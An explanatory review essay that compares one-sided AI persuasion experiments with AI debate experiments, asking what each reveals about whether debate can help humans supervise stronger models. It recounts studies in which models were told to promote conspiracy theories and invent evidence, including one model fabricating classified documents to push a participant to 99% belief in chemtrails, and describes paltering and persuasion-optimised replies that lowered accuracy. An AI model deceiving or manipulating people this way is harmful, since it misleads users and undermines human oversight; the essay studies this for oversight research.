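# One-sided persuasion studies and adversarial debate as evidence about truth-finding

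## What persuasion studies and debate experiments each measure

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for almost any conclusion, true or false. Researchers use two kinds of experiment to study how such arguments affect people. In a one-sided persuasion study, one advocate argues for a conclusion unopposed, and the researchers measure how far the listener's belief moves. In a debate experiment, two advocates argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them tries to pick the right one.

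Persuasion studies have found that models can move people toward falsehoods about as well as toward truths. Some debate experiments have found that human judges answer more accurately after hearing two opposed advocates. These findings seem to conflict, but whether the first counts against debate depends partly on what each kind of experiment measures.

### How a persuasion study runs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 3,996 Americans that follow the usual pattern. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and described it in their own words. A model condensed the description to one sentence, which the participant rated on a slider from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered strictly between 25 and 75, so that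 everyone could move in either direction. They then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The chat ran until the participant had sent ten messages or pressed an exit button, which appeared after their second message. Participants then rated the same sentence again on the same slider.

The belief shift is the difference between the two ratings, and the persuadee is the person whose belief the study tries to change. In the first of the four studies, the average shift was 13.6 points toward the conspiracy in one group and 12.1 points away from it in the other.

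A before-and-after difference can mislead because ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Costello and colleagues ran no control group because earlier experiments with the same set-up had found almost no change in people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Other studies do use control groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues, and defined the effect as the difference in average final opinion between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who had none. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, which also removes any effect of simply talking to an AI.

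Both political studies measure agreement with a policy stance, which can't be marked correct or incorrect. A ten-point shift therefore shows that the advocate has influence, but not whether people moved toward the truth or away from it. The conspiracy studies come closer to measuring truth-finding, since an automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false. But their main result is reported in points on a slider, not as the share of participants who ended up right.

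### Why debate was proposed, and how an experiment runs

Debate was first proposed to solve a problem in supervising AI models. Developers train models partly by asking people which outputs they prefer and pushing the model toward those. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that this works when people can do the task themselves, or can at least recognise a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. It fails when an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for the person to see. A second model could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may be bogus, so somebody has to be able to reply to the criticism, and somebody has to be able to challenge that reply. Continuing this exchange produces a debate.

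"AI safety via debate" proposes a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent's only goal is to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent says Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the line of argument that two strong opponents choose to fight over, rather than everything relevant to the two destinations.

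Irving and colleagues also gave a formal version, in which an algorithm H with limited (polynomial) running time replaces the human judge. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one advocate can send H a message x, a claim q passes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that at least one message leads H to accept q. This gives the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, q passes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that some message leads H to accept q whatever the reply. If the two sides alternate for a polynomial number of turns, H can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains P and NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

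Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, but the formulas show why the opponent matters. A single advocate wins if any one message convinces the judge, H. This is harmless if no message can fool H, but if H is a person whom a skilled speaker can mislead, it is almost exactly the danger that persuasion studies document. Whether an opponent removes that danger for human judges is an empirical question, and the whole proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues also worried that judges might side with whatever they already believed.

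"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate without people. Two programs saw a handwritten digit. One claimed the true label and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Part of that increase came from the classifier having only two labels to compare instead of ten, although the liar could use whichever of the nine false labels worked best. When the classifier had to choose among all ten, the honest side won 74.4% of the time.

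*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a full experiment with human judges. In its main condition, people debated in place of models, and most of them came from New York University's debate team. Each question concerned a science fiction story and came with two answers, one of them correct. Only the debaters had the story. Irving and colleagues had suggested this kind of information asymmetry as a stand-in for superior ability, because no model could yet outthink people across the board.

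The judge began by stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the two debaters took turns. A debater's turn could run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be word-for-word quotations that the interface highlighted as genuine. The judge could ask questions, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

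log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t the number of times the judge asked for another round. Going from 80% to 90% on the right answer earns 0.17 points, which pays for three extra rounds and not for a fourth.

The main outcome in debate experiments is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the true answer. This figure means little without a baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without advocates. When judges have not read the story, the baseline is close to chance, and their opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. On other material, researchers have to measure the baseline. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and had them answer every question unaided. When the debate was about an article hidden from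 the judge, they also had the judge answer with access to the article, which gives a practical upper limit on accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each human judge for an answer before and after the debate. Persuasion studies use the same before-and-after design, but here the questions had known correct answers.

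### Consultancy, the design in between

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, with a single consultant arguing for one answer and a judge who may ask questions. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge read as much argument per round as in a debate. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of current training practice, in which a person who can't tell true from false rewards a model for sounding right.

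In assigned consultancy, the advocate is given an answer to defend, and that answer is correct half the time. In open consultancy, the advocate argues for whichever answer it believes. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the open consultant chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text-only questions without one and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would have matched those scores in open consultancy but scored 50% in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues therefore call assigned consultancy a weak baseline, and beating it is a modest achievement for debate.

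Consultancy is also the closest to how people ordinarily use a model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a consultant. Consultancy has a single advocate, like a persuasion study, but it also has a question, a verdict and an answer key, like debate.

### Belief shift is not accuracy

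A judge might start with a confidence of 50 out of 100 in the true answer. Hearing only the honest advocate would raise it by 15 points, and hearing only the dishonest one would lower it by 12. Two persuasion studies would show two large effects, one of them toward a falsehood. If the effects add when she hears both advocates, she ends at 53 and picks the right answer. Similarly, a persuadee whose confidence in a false claim rises from 5 to 35 still rejects the claim, even though the 30-point shift would count as a huge effect in any persuasion study.

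Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured both persuasion and accuracy in the same sessions. People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims true or false, heard either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then answered again. When a consultant argued a falsehood to judges who had started out right, only 49.3% of them were still right at the end. When a consultant argued the truth to judges who had started out wrong, 74.7% switched to the right answer. The published percentages imply that 164 of the 448 consultancy sessions ended in a changed answer. Overall accuracy in those sessions changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. Fewer answers changed in the debate sessions, 117 out of 448, but accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

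Consultants arguing for wrong answers persuaded about half of the initially correct judges to change their minds, but consultants arguing for correct answers persuaded a larger share of the initially wrong judges. The gap between these rates is a better guide to debate than the wrong consultants' success rate alone, because judges in a debate hear both sides. The wrong consultants' rate by itself would have been good reason to expect debate to go badly. The gap is only a rough measure, since the initially correct and initially wrong judges were not assessing the same claims.

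### What differs between the settings

A typical persuasion study and a typical debate differ in at least six ways.

- A debate has an opponent. In a persuasion study only the persuadee can object, and persuadees don't write much: roughly 120 words per conversation in the studies by Costello and colleagues, against an average of 820 to 2,580 from the model.
- A debate judge knows that somebody is arguing a false side, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Persuadees may have no such cue. Costello and Pennycook (2026), in *Just the Facts*, note that the original experiments on talking people out of conspiracy theories introduced the AI as neutral. In the later studies the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, yet in the first of them people who had just heard a model argue for a conspiracy rated it, on average, near the midpoint between unbiased and biased,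 about where others put the model that argued against one.
- The judge has to decide. A persuadee can leave the slider at 50, and in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could walk away after two turns and still collect the fee.
- Being right may carry a reward, though less often than one might assume. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour whatever they scored. In the 2026 contest between models and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues offered bonuses of up to £1,000, and the money went to the persuaders.
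- Time differs, with a lot of overlap. Median conversations ran from about 5 to 14 minutes in the persuasion studies that report a median, and Rahman and colleagues' tasks averaged about 11. Carro and colleagues capped each debater at three turns of 100 words, so their judges read far less argument than many persuadees do.
- Access to evidence varies most of all. Michael and colleagues' judges saw quotations they could trust. In three of their four studies, Costello and colleagues gave the model explicit permission to invent its evidence, and the persuadee had only the model's word for it.

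Some of these features may also explain why debate experiments get different results. The first experiments on the same kind of reading questions used debates of one or two rounds and found no significant benefit for judges. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to longer debates, a judge who could not read any of the story, and letting the judge ask questions.

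Persuasion studies and debates differ in all six features, so comparing their outcomes can't show how much the opponent, or any other single feature, changes the result. Assigned consultancy helps because it removes the opponent from a debate and leaves most of the other features unchanged.

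## What unopposed models have persuaded people to believe

The conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model can talk people into falsehoods. The same model argued both for and against conspiracy theories, so if the theories are false, the results give an estimate of the truth advantage, which is how much further people move when the model argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. A large truth advantage would help a debate judge who can't check the facts herself.

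### The same model on both sides

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained so that it almost never refused a request. The prompt for promoting the conspiracy told the model to build the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert and persist if the participant pushed it off topic. The debunking prompt was identical except that it told the model to argue against the conspiracy. Both prompts allowed the model to invent evidence.

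One participant was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model immediately agreed and described secret programmes, supposedly classified documents, and air samples said to contain barium, aluminium and strontium. When the participant became alarmed, the model responded with sympathy and moved on to health damage and the lack of public consent. By the end, the participant wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help with change, and was 99% sure of the theory.

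Most people moved much less than that. The average rise of nearly 14 points and the average fall of about 12 were not significantly different. Study 2 used ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place and found similar averages, a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9. The safeguards did not make the model argue for conspiracies any less readily. A real difference between the rise and the fall is still possible, but the published confidence intervals make a large one unlikely. They imply a truth advantage between about −4 and +1 points in Study 1, and between about −2 and +4 in Study 2.

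Large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, a difference the averages don't show. In Study 1, belief fell by 40 points or more for 16% of them, and rose by as much for about half that share of the people who heard the case for their theory. Arguing for a theory more often produced small shifts. Costello and colleagues suggest that the case for a theory left many people thinking it might have some merit, while the case against led a smaller number to give theirs up almost entirely. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and part of it may be arithmetic, since the debunking group started at an average of 55 and had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

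The size of the effect also varied by topic. Among people who chose the theory that 9/11 was an inside job, belief rose by 19 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 26 when it argued against it. For theories about COVID-19, belief rose by about 20 points or fell by about 17. These groups are small (43 and 101 people), so the differences between topics may well be noise. The choice of topics affects what the headline result means. Costello and colleagues treat conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence behind them, which seems fair for most of the theories. But one of the common picks, that COVID-19 originated in a laboratory, is not plainly false, and for a few theories like this, a model that raised belief may not have misled anybody.

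Participants also liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy. In Study 1 they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the debunking version, and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale). Their trust in AI also rose more. Participants in Study 2 had the same preferences. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had chosen theories they found half plausible, so the debunking model had to contradict them and the pro-conspiracy model didn't. But the arguments that people rated as stronger did not change their beliefs significantly more.

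### When the model has to tell the truth

In Study 3 the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the results with those of the first two studies, with changes in belief rounded to whole points. The last column gives the average score that an automated fact-checker with web access assigned to the model's claims, where 100 is completely accurate.

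| Study | Model and instruction | Average rise when arguing for | Average fall when arguing against | Truth advantage | Accuracy of claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o retrained not to refuse, free to invent | 14 | 12 | −2 | 70 / 79 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o, free to invent | 12 | 13 | +1 | 77 / 89 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 5 | 11 | +6 | 90 / 91 |

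A single instruction cut the conspiracy side's effect by more than half and barely changed the other side's. This is the clearest advantage for the truth in any of these experiments, although part of it has little to do with the audience. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to. They read 60 of these transcripts and found that the model often began by defending the theory, then drifted into arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. In the conversations where the model failed to promote the theory, belief in it fell by 14.4 points.

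Costello and colleagues therefore compared only the conversations in which the model promoted the theory with the debunking conversations in which it would have promoted the theory if asked. The gap shrank to 3.2 points but remained statistically significant. So roughly half of the original gap reflects GPT-4o's reluctance to argue a false case in earnest, and the rest seems to reflect how persuasive the arguments were.

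The rest also warrants caution because the researchers did not preregister Study 3 separately, and they label all its results exploratory. They also recruited new participants, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two studies, so the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 does not compare randomly assigned groups. The gap between the two sides within Study 3 is a safer finding because it does compare randomly assigned groups.

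Even with the instruction, the model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory, partly by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can emphasize the suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem to imply a third. Checking the claims one at a time would not catch this. In the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. These figures may overstate the effect of paltering alone, because a theory with some truth in it gives the model more accurate things to say and may also be easier to believe.

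Study 4 reused the prompts that allowed invention with four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4), keeping their developers' default safeguards. A newer model may refuse to promote a conspiracy, and each refusal shrinks the average effect even though nobody has resisted a bad argument. The researchers separately scored whether the model tried to persuade in the assigned direction and whether it openly refused, but their main preregistered analysis included every conversation. A truth advantage calculated that way combines the model's reluctance with the audience's judgement. Only the audience's judgement would help a debate judge, because the advocate on the wrong side of a debate is supposed to try to win.

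### Does lying make a model more persuasive?

The 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues complicates the impression from Study 3 that false claims accounted for much of the persuasion. They did find that methods which made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. In one of these methods, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. The model doing the persuading then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the average opinion shift and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody had asked for false claims, but the system chose replies without regard to whether they were true.

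By contrast, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised its accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't measurably change its persuasiveness.

The biggest losses of accuracy came from changes in the model version and the prompt. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective. It shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But with the facts-and-evidence prompt, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts.

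Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would achieve. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all the conditions they tested. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports a guess from David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, that this happens because a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

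On that account, the number of claims persuades people, and the falsehoods are a by-product. Two results support this. The number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is hardly enough to show whether fabrication helps.

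This result differs from Study 3, where honesty reduced the conspiracy side's effect by more than half, most likely because of the subject matter. On a question such as how to fund the health service, each side has plenty of true points, so a model can make many claims without inventing any. Someone arguing that the moon landings were faked will run out of true evidence much sooner. If so, the size of the truth advantage will vary with how much true material the false side has. Neither group of researchers tested this directly.

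### Champion debaters against a faster writer

For their 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy issues by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and practised on real participants beforehand. A conversation with one of them moved people 8.3 slider points on average, and a conversation with an AI moved people 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

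These debaters persuaded members of the public one to one, by text, and the contest compared their conversations with a separate set held by the AI. They never faced the AI in front of a judge, so they could not rebut its claims, and rebuttal is a large part of what competitive debaters train for.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message and sent them in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second study, the researchers limited some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and pace. They also invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points without the limits, but its advantage was 0.0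 points with them (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

Slowing the AI also cut the checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this drop is why its advantage disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

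The number of claims doesn't explain all the results, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's average conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters therefore seem to have persuaded more per claim than the AI, perhaps because they chose their claims more carefully or because something else in their messages helped. The experiment also changed message length, delay and number of claims together, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

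After each conversation, participants rated how far they felt their partner had lied or made things up. These ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 would mean no relationship. This is the most worrying result for anyone relying on a judge to spot lies. Inaccurate claims were also linked to the feeling of having learned a lot, just as strongly as accurate ones were.

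Most of the effect on opinions had worn off within a year. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. In their 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

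The decay matters a great deal for elections but hardly at all for debate, where the judge gives a verdict as soon as the arguments end. Participants in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, but that does not easily explain the small part of the effect that lasts for months.

### Rival candidates, one bot per voter

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, built chatbots for both sides of an election, but each voter talked to only one. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers randomly matched people with a bot that supported either the candidate they already preferred or the rival. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they at least had a reason to be on their guard.

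More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The bots shifted opposition voters much more, by about 10 points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. When the researchers stopped the bots from using facts, the bots became much less persuasive, which is consistent with the other political studies.

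Subtracting one American figure from the other doesn't show that a voter who heard both bots would move about two points toward Harris. The figures come from different groups of voters, the 3.9 points from Trump's supporters and the 1.51 from Harris's. Even if both came from the same group, the subtraction would assume that each bot's arguments work just as well on someone who has heard the other side.

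The bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the bots to be truthful. In the United States, the less accurate bot was also less persuasive, but this is poor evidence that voters noticed the errors. The two bots promoted different candidates to different audiences, and either difference could explain the gap in persuasion.

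The journal's referees raised a problem that also applies to other one-sided studies. In the review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which covers an earlier draft of the same paper, one referee doubted that a shift of two or three points would matter in a national election full of competing messages. Another noted that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

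### What the designs leave unmeasured

None of these experiments had two advocates argue opposite sides to the same person. The closest was the corrective conversation after the pro-conspiracy chats in Costello and colleagues' studies, but that conversation began only after participants had learned that the first AI may have lied to them. The truth advantage in the table therefore comes from comparing two different groups of people, each of which heard only one side.

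Very different listeners could produce those averages. Some people might believe whatever they have just heard, and would end up roughly where they started after hearing both sides. Others might be unable to judge a single argument but easily tell which of two is better, just as someone who can't tell whether a note is in tune may still hear which of two notes is higher. Both groups would look gullible in a one-sided study, but only the second would judge debates well.

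The correlation of 0.05 comes from people who had no particular reason to doubt one claim more than another. It isn't evidence of how they would have reacted if someone had identified the false claim and explained what was wrong with it.

Most of these studies also measure only stated opinions. A few quiz experiments have paid people for correct answers, but the participants here had no stake in being right. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to measuring a real decision in their final experiment, which let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

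In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. They then combined that likelihood with how strongly the post supported or opposed the theory. This separates belief from willingness to share, which a belief rating does not, since a person can come to suspect that a theory is true and still not want to repeat it in public. But the posts were hypothetical, and participants did not have to defend them publicly.

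## The argument from one-sided persuasion to debate, premise by premise

Nobody in the persuasion experiments heard both sides argue, but it is tempting to guess from them how a debate would go. The pessimistic guess rests on four premises:

1. Unopposed models move people toward false conclusions about as far as toward true ones.
2. Listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones as they hear them.
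3. A debate judge is like those listeners.
4. An opponent offsets the false case but gives the judge no better way of telling which case is true.

The argument's conclusion is that debate does not find the truth. The first two premises summarise experimental results. The other two are assumptions about a setting that those experiments did not cover, and the argument depends most on the last one.

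### Whether falsehood persuades as well as truth

Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage when the model was free to invent evidence, and results with newer models were mostly similar. In their fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 17 when it argued against them. Grok 4 raised belief by 21 points and lowered it by 19, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 and lowered it by 25. GPT-5.2 was the exception, but it mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, so its results are weak evidence about how people respond to a determined liar.

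However, the result depends on what the advocate is allowed to say. In the third study, the truth had an advantage when the model had to use accurate arguments, and the designer of a debate can impose similar rules. The speaker's beliefs may also matter. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a model argues better for an answer it believes. That would give an advantage to whichever answer the model believes, whether or not it is true.

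Costello and colleagues also take some comfort from the very large shifts, which were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. This difference probably matters less for a judge than it seems to. All participants started within 25 points of the midpoint, so a shift of 26 points would have carried any of them across it, and a shift of 40 would not have changed the verdict further.

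### Whether listeners can spot false claims

The near-zero correlation between inaccuracy and suspicion in the contest with champion debaters is the strongest evidence that listeners can't tell when claims are false. Among the four newer models, 41% of Claude's claims were false when it promoted a conspiracy theory, against 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Yet Grok raised belief only about two points less than Claude did. The researchers assigned people to models at random, but the models surely differ in ways other than honesty. Costello and colleagues conclude that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation".

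That may be too strong, since the participants had no particular reason to check anything. The mock social media posts in the fourth study suggest that people were more cautious when they imagined speaking in public. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Among those who heard the case for a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Costello and colleagues think people may take more care when sharing a falsehood could damage their reputation.

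People may have taken that care because they noticed which claims were false, which would be encouraging, or simply because they dislike looking like conspiracy theorists, whatever they privately think. The gap in sharing was just as large among participants whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's position, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### Whether a judge is like a persuadee

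In some respects, persuasion study participants closely resemble debate judges. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a claim, and a judge who has not read the story behind a question is also unsure. Both have to rely on fluent text from an advocate who seems to know more than they do.

The most relevant difference is that a debate judge knows one of the advocates is wrong. This should make her more cautious, but it doesn't tell her which one to distrust. She could respond with scepticism, believing every argument less, when she needs sensitivity, believing good arguments more and bad ones less.

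Picking judges who are hard to persuade runs into the same problem. Costello and colleagues pooled their four studies and estimated how much final belief in a theory differed between people who heard the case for it and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 39 points in the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 points in the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. A panel of frequent AI users might therefore resist the liar better, but it would probably also be harder for the honest debater to persuade.

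### Whether an opponent only cancels the false case

A judge who can't check the first advocate's claims can't check the second's either. A liar can accuse an opponent of lying as easily as an honest debater can, and the accusation is one more claim the judge can't check. Consistent with this, the earliest debate experiments with human judges, which allowed only one or two rounds, found no significant benefit from debate.

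But a reply, unlike a free-standing case, can identify a particular false claim, supply the context that a true but misleading claim left out, and narrow a broad dispute to a point the judge can settle.

The corrective conversations after the pro-conspiracy chats allow a rough test of whether the effects of hearing each side simply add. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, adding the average rise and the average fall would leave someone who heard both cases 1.5 points above their starting belief. After the correction, people ended up 5.8 points below it, about 7 points lower than if the effects had added. In the second study, the same calculation gives a difference of only 2 points.

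The result seems to involve more than cancellation, but the quality of the rebuttal may have had little to do with it. The researchers had just told participants that the first AI had misled them, which is information no debate judge gets. The correction also came last, and the first AI had no chance to answer it.

### What follows if all four premises hold

Suppose the premises are all true and the two cases are equally persuasive. The cases cancel out, and the judge falls back on whatever she believed beforehand. She is right half the time if she had no idea, and 73% of the time if that would have been her accuracy without the debate. Debate is then useless, but it doesn't make the false side win more often.

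That would still defeat the purpose of debate, because developers who trained a model on such verdicts would be rewarding it for agreeing with the judges' existing opinions. But a method that adds nothing needs a different remedy from one that misleads.

A toy model with made-up numbers shows how the parts fit together. Let p be the chance that the judge picks the true answer. The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. The toy model sets

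ln(p/(1 − p)) = prior + T − F + G.

The prior is how far the judge leans toward the truth before anyone speaks. T is how far the true case moves the judge toward the truth, and F is how far the false case moves the judge away from it. G, the rebuttal gain, is what the judge learns from the two advocates answering each other, beyond their separate effects. T or F is zero if the advocate for that case is absent, and G is zero unless both advocates take part.

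The table starts from an even prior of 0. Both pulls equal 1 except in the last row, where the false case is more persuasive.

| Who argues | Log-odds for the truth | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50% |
| Honest advocate only | 1 | 73% |
| Dishonest advocate only | −1 | 27% |
| Both, rebuttal gain 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both, rebuttal gain 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Both, rebuttal gain 2 | 2 | 88% |
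| Both, rebuttal gain −1 | −1 | 27% |
| Both, false pull 1.5, rebuttal gain 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

In assigned consultancy the advocate is honest half the time, so accuracy averages 50%. With the same two pulls, debate accuracy could be 27%, 50%, 73% or 88%, depending entirely on the rebuttal gain. Debate improves on the unaided judge whenever T + G is greater than F. One-sided studies estimate only T and F, so they can show how much rebuttal gain a debate needs but not how much it produces.

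With an even prior, debate favours falsehood only if the exchange itself misleads the judge, as in the row with a rebuttal gain of −1, or if the false case is more persuasive than the true one and the exchange does too little to make up the difference, as in the final row. Neither condition follows from the four premises.

Suppose the judge now leans toward the truth, with a prior of 1, and both pulls are still 1. Without any rebuttal gain, debate leaves her accuracy at 73%. In assigned consultancy she is right 88% of the time with an honest advocate and 50% with a dishonest one, for an average of 69%. Debate comes out ahead even though she learned nothing from the exchange. If her prior is −1, consultancy comes out ahead, at 31% to 27%. So a lead of a few points over assigned consultancy isn't, by itself, evidence that rebuttal helps.

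Measuring the gain properly takes four conditions on the same questions: nobody argues, only the honest advocate argues, only the dishonest one does, or both do. Taking the log-odds of the judges' accuracy in each condition,

G = both − honest only − dishonest only + nobody.

Even this would mix the effect of the advocates' replies with the effect of hearing two cases, because a judge may benefit from comparing the cases even if neither advocate replies. Separating the two effects would require a fifth condition, in which both advocates make opening statements and then stop.

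The toy model also ignores that persuadees supply some counterarguments themselves. The pull of a false case measured in a persuasion study is what remains after those objections, so if the opponent in a debate makes the same ones, the measured pull already includes some of the rebuttal gain. The effects may not add up in log-odds either. A judge who has just heard a strong case may discount the next one, or she may side with whoever spoke last, and the formula counts any such departure from addition as rebuttal gain. The gain will also vary with the question, and a single number for "debate" would hide that variation.

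*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) contains a more careful version of the same sum. In one of its models, two debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge, who treats each fact as independent evidence. Each fact shifts the judge's log-odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact if the answer is true divided by its probability if the answer is false. Each debater does best by presenting the strongest facts for their side, and the judge's final log-odds are her prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence presented for the answer, minus the weight of the evidence presented against it.

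Debate can still work well in this model without any rebuttal gain, because the debaters can reveal only true facts, so the two pulls reflect the real balance of evidence. The judge's remaining error is the difference between the amounts of evidence that the two sides have not yet presented. In the conspiracy experiments, part of the pull came from invented evidence, so the balance between a real case and an invented one might not reflect the real evidence.

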